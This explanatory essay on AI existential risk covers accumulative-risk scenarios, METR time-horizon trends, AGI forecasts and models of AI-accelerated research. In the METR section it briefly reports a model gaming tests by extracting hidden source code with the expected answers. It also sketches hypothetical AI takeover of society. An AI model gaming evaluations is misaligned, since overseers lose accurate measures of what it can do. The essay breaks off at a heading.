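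Ord's test also requires a guess about what would happen without the risk in question. If the countries at war would still have half the chance of making an equally deadly pathogen without AI, removing AI would lower the total risk by 5 percentage points, not 6.

If forecasters count each catastrophe only once, the choice of rule can change AI's share of the risk by at most the share that comes from mixed cases involving AI, which is 20 percentage points in the example. The choice would hardly matter if mixed cases made up only 2% of the risk. If they made up most of it, a ranking of separate causes would mean very little. Forecasters could avoid much of the confusion by estimating the main combinations separately.

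### Decisive and accumulative AI risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" AI risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until another event triggers an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made it hard to know what is true, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

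The trigger could instead be a solar storm that cuts off the power. A forecaster who counts catastrophes by their trigger would then put the collapse under natural risks, even if society would have survived the storm without the earlier harm from AI. This would understate AI's share of the risk.

Some gradual scenarios have no collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes one by Krook in which people slowly lose their autonomy until AI systems control society. This would be closer to a permanent dystopia than to a collapse, and people might be unable to say when the catastrophe happened.

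Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover, and replies that the modern world is much more connected. Covid, for example, began as an outbreak in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse could spread further than before, but much weaker evidence that it would be permanent, since connections that spread a failure don't necessarily stop the survivors from rebuilding.

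### The case for separate lists

People who prefer to list causes separately can accept that disasters interact and still doubt that this adds much existential risk. Rozendal thinks even a major disaster may be much more likely to disrupt the world than to cause a collapse, though the disruption could have important long-term effects. Extinction requires something that reaches almost everyone, including people who never depended on the power grid. poppinfresh estimated that if a great-power war happened, there would be only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of it leaving humanity weak enough for a later disaster to destroy it.

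Ord uses arithmetic to argue that interactions between risks matter most when they make the largest risks worse. If two disasters are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. In one of Ord's examples, there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change, which would make another risk ten times greater. If that risk is natural pandemics, which Ord puts at 0.01%, this adds less than 0.005 percentage points to total existential risk. But if the strain of dealing with climate change raised the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by just a tenth, it would add about 1.3 points. AI could therefore remain the largest cause of existential risk even if many risks interact.

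The arithmetic is less reassuring if one disaster makes the next much more likely. If the first of Ord's two disasters raised the chance of the second from 1% to 30%, the chance of both would be 0.3%, 30 times higher than before. The argument about extinction also leaves out collapses that are permanent but don't kill everyone, so it will not persuade someone who doubts that survivors would rebuild.

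Accounts of systemic risk also rarely give probabilities. Manheim does not estimate how likely a collapse from fragility is compared with other disasters, and Kasirzadeh gives no probability for accumulative risk. Detailed stories, like arguments with many steps, can seem more likely than they are. Without numbers, it is hard to tell whether fragility should change the ranking of causes or only the way people describe them. Leaving fragility out of a table in effect gives it a value of zero, but the missing numbers are not evidence that the risk is small.

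### What could test fragility

Researchers could start with supply chains and repeat the study of shared suppliers every few years, concentrating on food, fuel, medicine and electricity. If more and more firms depended on the same few suppliers, with no substitutes, that would support Manheim's hypothesis. It would count against the hypothesis if firms found and removed such weak points after each failure.

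Researchers could also compare how much damage spreads from shocks of similar size. The container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, which cost billions of dollars in lost trade, but one case cannot show a trend. Records of many port closures, blackouts and crop failures could show whether knock-on losses are growing relative to the original damage, and whether recovery is taking longer. Kasirzadeh suggests computer simulations of how harms from AI interact, and monitoring for signs that a system is close to a tipping point. The simulations would need to predict disruptions that their designers had not used to build them.

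Trials could test whether people can still return to simpler methods. For example, a government could ask some farms, hospitals and water companies to work for a week without remote servers, and record what stopped. These trials would reveal missing backups, but they would be weaker evidence about a worldwide failure, because participants could still get help from everyone else.

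## Forecasting when a takeoff will begin

How much of this century's existential risk comes from AI depends partly on when a takeoff would begin, meaning when AI matches human experts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) give separate forecasts for when a takeoff would begin and how fast it would go. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years after that.

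Forecasters also choose different milestones. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland and Kokotajlo belong to, mostly tries to predict when the "automated coder" will arrive. This is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It could arrive well before AI matches experts in law or management. The group has a separate milestone, closer to the start of a takeoff, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher working under human supervision.

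To put a date on any of these, forecasters can extend a measured trend in AI ability or ask well-informed people.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It tracks each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a human two hours.

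METR measures how long each task takes by paying skilled people to attempt it as quickly as they can, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people start with little knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one a new employee could do in two hours. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.

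METR fits a curve to each model's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *α* reflects the model's ability, and *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the *t* at which *p* is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the *t* at which *p* is 0.8.

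Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists figures from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

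The two horizons for Mythos Preview imply that *β* is about 0.56, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the model's odds of success by a little over 40%. The same curve gives the model a 34% chance of completing a 40-hour task. It would also put the 99% horizon at three or four minutes, but METR does not report that figure because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

An average horizon doesn't show how much a model's success rate varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

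The measurements have become less reliable as models have improved. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead. METR (2026) also found in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited flaws in the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

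In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives results from a new set of tasks, some much longer and some more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks that models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times behind these figures are estimates.

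### Extending the trend

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every 7 months. In January 2026, it revised its tasks and found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the older tasks (METR, 2026). In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 4 months and Lifland used 4.5.

Suppose that fully automating coding requires an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. This was Kokotajlo's median estimate in that update. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in April 2026, the number of doublings needed is

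log₂(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 9.3

At four months each, these doublings take about 37 months, so the horizon would reach a year in May 2029. The table shows how the date changes with the doubling time and the horizon required.

| Doubling time | One working year | Three working years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Early 2029 | Mid-2029 |
| 4 months | May 2029 | December 2029 |
| 4.5 months | October 2029 | May 2030 |
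| 7 months | September 2031 | August 2032 |

Starting from METR's November figures hardly changes the result. If the 80% horizon is still between a fifth and a sixth of the 50% horizon, a 50% horizon of one working week implies an 80% horizon of about 7 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would then reach one year in about April 2029.

Errors in the horizons matter less than errors in the growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of four months, such an error would move the forecast date by only about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks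 to stronger people, which could bias the trend.

Growth might also speed up. Someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings could be easier than earlier ones. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a year in May 2028, a year earlier than with steady growth. It becomes infinite by August 2029, meaning that AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length. People disagree strongly about how much acceleration to expect, and the data cannot yet settle it.

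There are also reasons to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that recent growth came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a company's computing budget, the company can't increase it as quickly. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figures don't show a slowdown yet.

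Short-range forecasts have missed in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that 50% horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. That month, GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered this forecast much too low. By November, models had reached about 40 hours on METR's new tasks.

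### What a time horizon leaves out

The main weakness of this method is that nobody knows which horizon would amount to full automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite horizon would. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much, not because of any measured relationship between horizon and automation.

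METR's tasks also differ from most jobs in having clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. Real projects often depend on other people, background knowledge and goals that are hard to score. METR's November tests included a few tasks that required more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Faisal adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier was "clearly below" it. AI is therefore improving at this kind of work, but there are too few such tasks to estimate how fast.

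Companies' records of their own work suggest that AI agents' time horizons on that work are much shorter than METR's estimates. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. Their 50% horizon on this work is therefore probably two or three hours, less than a tenth of the working-week horizon that METR measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. According to Faisal, Naam estimated the horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

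Naam's figures are rough, partly because they rely on a separate index of AI ability to estimate what the models would have scored on METR's tasks. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, and if a fifth of tasks of every length were impossible, even a perfect model could barely reach 80%. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

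A constant 33-fold gap would delay automation by only five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. The delay would be far longer if horizons on real work also grew more slowly, as Naam found they did at OpenAI between June and October 2026. Starting from 16 minutes in October, the 80% horizon would reach a working year in about 2039 if it doubled every year, and in about 2052 if it doubled every two years. Four months of data from one company are too little to show which pace is realistic.

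Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extend a different trend, the amount by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in about 21 months, and the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. This method avoids having to choose a horizon, but the present speed-up is uncertain. METR measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study it thought was biased downwards, while Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times in a survey. Starting from 1.2 would move Kokotajlo's date to May 2029, and starting from 1.04 to spring 2030.

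### Asking experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It was part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who regularly answer questions about AI. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

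- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. They then estimated the date, assuming this would happen. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

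The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not reach agreement this century. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% to account for this gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance would pass 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two questions.

The panel also forecast METR's 80% horizon. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, nearly matching both forecasts. The median expert thought there was about a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster thought the same of 2028. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours less than six months after Mythos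 Preview's release.

This is a reason to move the experts' AGI date earlier, but it is hard to say by how much. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 because they thought horizons would grow slowly should change their mind, but someone who thinks we can learn little about most occupations from tasks with checkable answers has less reason to.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than any of this evidence does. In their 2023 survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some participants when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. The forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks but not until 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Perhaps people who are asked about occupations picture a surgeon or a teacher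 and notice difficulties that they miss when they think about tasks in general.

People in these surveys also gave later dates when asked how likely AI is to arrive within a set number of years than when asked in which year the chance will reach a set level. The panel's definition of AGI mentions "every" occupation, so its median might have been earlier if the question had been about tasks. Neither question is obviously more accurate.

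### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was then 2028. During 2025 the group moved its forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 it moved them earlier again. The next table gives its median dates for the automated coder.

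| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The change in early 2026 came mostly from METR's data. Both forecasters had previously used a doubling time of 5.5 months. With about 12 doublings left, shortening that to four months brings the date forward by about a year and a half. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one brings it forward by only another six months. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the group shortened its forecasts sharply again, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same month, also found that AI was probably speeding up progress at Anthropic.

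In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. New data had raised this to about 75% by July, and in August they estimated 70% to 90%. At 65%, the events that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the range for the 65% pace to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

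The overall score combines very different results. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on METR's 80% horizon was 66% as fast as the scenario's published graph predicted, but that graph contained an error. Progress was 104% as fast as the group's model implied.

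The forecasters graded their own work and chose how to combine the measures. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories, for example, gives 75% instead of 65%. Even so, a scenario that many readers found absurdly fast was closer to events than one in which AI progress stalled. The scenario matches records of real work much less well. By Naam's calculation, it implied 80% horizons more than 100 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google.

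### The case for later dates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Hospitals, banks and courts would similarly have to change their rules and habits to make full use of AI, and they have good reasons to be careful when mistakes could do serious harm.

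This is a strong argument that the economic effects will be slow, but a weaker one about when a takeoff will begin. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is trained, even if hospitals take another twenty years to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that ability itself can be slow to improve, because developers often need experience from real use to make a system reliable, and this can take a long time to collect. Self-driving car companies spent years gathering data on the road because they could not safely let the cars learn from serious accidents. If AI has to learn management or scientific judgement in a similar way, faster computers will not remove the delay.

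In a late 2025 article with members of the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that AI might soon do extremely well on most existing benchmarks but still fail at ordinary tasks. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests in November 2026 and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

Ege Erdil, formerly a researcher at Epoch AI, makes a different case in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Erdil expected AI that could do any remote job in around 2045. Computers have often mastered work that people find hard, such as chess, long before skills that people find easy. Erdil thought AI still lacked several such skills, including staying on track over a long project and learning on the job, and that each might take much more computing power. Developers have increased computing power several-fold each year, but limits on money, chips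 and electricity will prevent them from doing so for much longer.

Progress since then has weakened part of Erdil's case. Models have become much better at long projects, at least when a program can check the result. But Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier. If developers cannot find a good substitute for automatic checking in other kinds of work, the abilities models still lack could still take decades to develop.

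Two founders of Google DeepMind expect much earlier dates. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November, according to Digg, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65%. In 2011, Legg had already predicted human-level AI for around 2028, so his view has changed little. Both men can see their company's unpublished results, but they also have a commercial interest in people believing that AGI is near.

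### How careful people can differ by more than twenty years

Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 and the expert panel's 2050 are 22 years apart, partly because they are forecasts of different events. Kokotajlo's date is for an automated coder, which only has to replace programmers at an AI company. The panel's AGI has to beat excellent professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost, and then convince most of the panel. The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, while the panel's dates allow for regulation, war or a shortage of money.

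The rest of the gap depends mainly on whether recent trends will continue and carry over to other work. Disagreement about the required horizon is not enough to explain it, since requiring 100 working years instead of one adds fewer than seven doublings, or a little over two years at the recent pace. For the 80% horizon to reach one working year only in 2050, doublings would have to average about 30 months, more than seven times as long as now. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 must therefore expect a severe slowdown, or think that AI could manage year-long software projects and still lack abilities that most occupations need. Naam's figures make the second possibility easier to believe.

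Comparing medians also makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Lifland's median for the automated coder is January 2030, but with a 10% chance that it will arrive after October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, has a median of January 2029 and a 10% chance of arrival after January 2050. The panel's median expert gives roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039. Kokotajlo's range, however, is much narrower, with a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030.

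## AI that speeds up AI research

People who extrapolate a trend in AI ability assume that progress will keep coming from roughly the same sources at roughly the same rate. That assumption would fail if AI systems took over the research that improves them. Better AI would do more research, the research would produce still better AI, and each round could be faster than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the term "intelligence explosion" for AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. This would be a very fast takeoff, whenever it began.

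The loop can work through hardware or software. Better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction, while a company can use better software in its own research almost immediately. Most of the debate is therefore about software, meaning the data, algorithms and code that developers use to train and run AI on existing chips.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separately models two ways that better software speeds up research. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, while more capable software lets AI take over tasks that only people could do before. Capability matters because the tasks left to people can limit how fast research goes. If AI did 90% of the work instantly but people took as long as before on the other 10%, research could go at most ten times as fast.

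### When progress accelerates

The usual growth equation, in the form used by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, is

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *R*^*λ*

*A* is the quality of the software, measured by how much AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. *R* is research effort, and *θ* is a constant. If *φ* is below 1, each percentage improvement in the software is harder to find than the last. If *λ* is below 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Tom Davidson, whose definition of takeoff appeared earlier, and a co-author use a model of the same type.

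The returns parameter, *r*, combines the two exponents:

*r* = *λ* / (1 − *φ*)

The parameter *r* is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. If *λ* is 1, research effort here means the total to date, not the effort in a single year. Suppose AI does all the research and the company's computing power stays fixed. Doubling software quality then doubles the research effort. If *r* is 2, each doubling of total effort doubles software quality twice, so effort grows faster than the problems get harder. If *r* is 0.5, doubling software quality takes two doublings of total effort, and progress slows down.

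When *λ* is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Months for each of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 2 years |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 1.4 years |

Taken literally, any *r* above 1 means the software becomes infinitely good by a definite date, about 20 months after the start if *r* = 2. Real software must have limits, and *r* may fall as researchers use up the easier discoveries. Davidson and Houlden's model therefore includes the distance to those limits as well as *r*. It also includes the size of the initial speed-up when AI takes over research, and the diminishing returns to running many AI researchers in parallel.

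That initial speed-up would happen even with *r* below 1, because a company would suddenly have far more research labour. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) estimates that full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster, even if progress did not accelerate afterwards.

Nobody has a good measurement of *r* for AI software. Whitfill and Wu cite work by Ege Erdil and colleagues, who found that *r* could be above 1, though the evidence from different fields was mixed.

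### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

The table assumes that research effort grows in step with the number and quality of AI researchers. But they also need computing power for experiments. If a company had a million excellent AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra chips. If *σ* is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough for research effort to keep growing without limit. The next table holds computing power fixed and assumes that labour and computing power start out equally important.

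| *σ* | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

Whitfill and Wu show how the conditions for an explosion depend on *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, *r* only has to exceed 1. If *σ* is exactly 1 and labour and computing power matter equally, *r* has to exceed 2. If *σ* is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, and progress accelerates indefinitely only if *φ* is above 1. But if *φ* were above 1, a fixed number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

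Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This suggests that computing power and researchers are good substitutes, with a *σ* of 2.58. But models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, their estimate of *σ* was −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

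One estimate therefore makes an explosion plausible and the other nearly rules it out, and the data are too weak to choose between them. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess how much computing power went to research. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they accept that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

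Even if labour and computing power are poor substitutes for each other, AI could still greatly speed up research before reaching the ceiling. With a *σ* of 0.5, the ceiling is twice the starting level if labour and computing power are equally important, but ten times the starting level if computing power has only a tenth of the weight. AI researchers might also get more from each chip by choosing experiments more carefully, or by predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Whitfill and Wu assume that this predictive skill stays constant. If AI were much better at it than people, the same chips would support many more useful experiments.

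*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers shortages of computing power not just for experiments, but also for running the AI researchers and training the next model. A company with an excellent new algorithm might still have to wait months for the training run that puts it to use.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people should be sceptical that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He argues that good ideas tend to become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and growth eventually runs into physical limits. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than its inputs. In several fields, such as computer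 chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in performance.

Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but this is compatible with an *r* above 1. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace took about 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. While research effort doubled a little over four times, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so chip research had an *r* of around 5. AI software may have a much lower *r*, but growing difficulty alone does not put it below 1.

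The reply about slow growth in intelligence is weaker. The loop requires each gain in ability to produce enough additional research, which could happen even if AI's score on some scale of intelligence did not rise exponentially. If one more point on a benchmark index let a company automate a large part of its work, steady gains in points could produce rapid gains in research. It is hard to know whether this would continue far beyond human ability, since nobody has observed research by anything more capable than people.

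Thorstad's objections are most persuasive against an intelligence explosion that continues through many orders of magnitude, but a takeoff could be dangerous without growing that much. If AI went from matching experts to far exceeding them in a year and then slowed because of physical limits, Thorstad could be right about the singularity, but governments would still have had only a year to respond.

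### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has begun to work comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff were at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

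METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The table compares growth in these scores since October 2025 with growth in the earlier period.

| Basis for the estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
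| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

On the main estimate, Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. The figure was lower with all developers included, which METR thought could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not surprise METR.

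METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thought other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

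Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR did publish a graph of the benchmark scores, which lets other people partly test the 1.9 figure but not the 80%.

Bot Mutiny mentions two other problems. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Neither problem gives much reason to think the main estimate is too high or too low. The benchmarks are a bigger limitation, because they cover tasks with clear answers and Anthropic's models score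 close to the maximum on many of them.

Anthropic's own account had been more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the company's August risk report put the acceleration due to AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

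### How much faster the researchers must be working

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the productivity of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more in three steps:

1. AI ability grows through better software and through more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half of the growth and only software speeds up, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
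2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and *σ* is 1, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore suggests about 10 times for the present.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging, but people often overestimate how much AI helps them, and a different value of *σ* would change the second step a lot.

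Cotra compares a tenfold gain to each researcher having ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. The extra time would help more than hiring ten times as many people, who would have to coordinate and would often get in one another's way.

If the acceleration comes from extra AI labour, it counts against the most pessimistic views about computing power. With a *σ* of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour could more than double research effort, so a threefold gain in software progress would be impossible. Davidson also concludes that the evidence rules out strong versions of the bottleneck view. But Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power could still become a serious constraint later, and always found that version more plausible.

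### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

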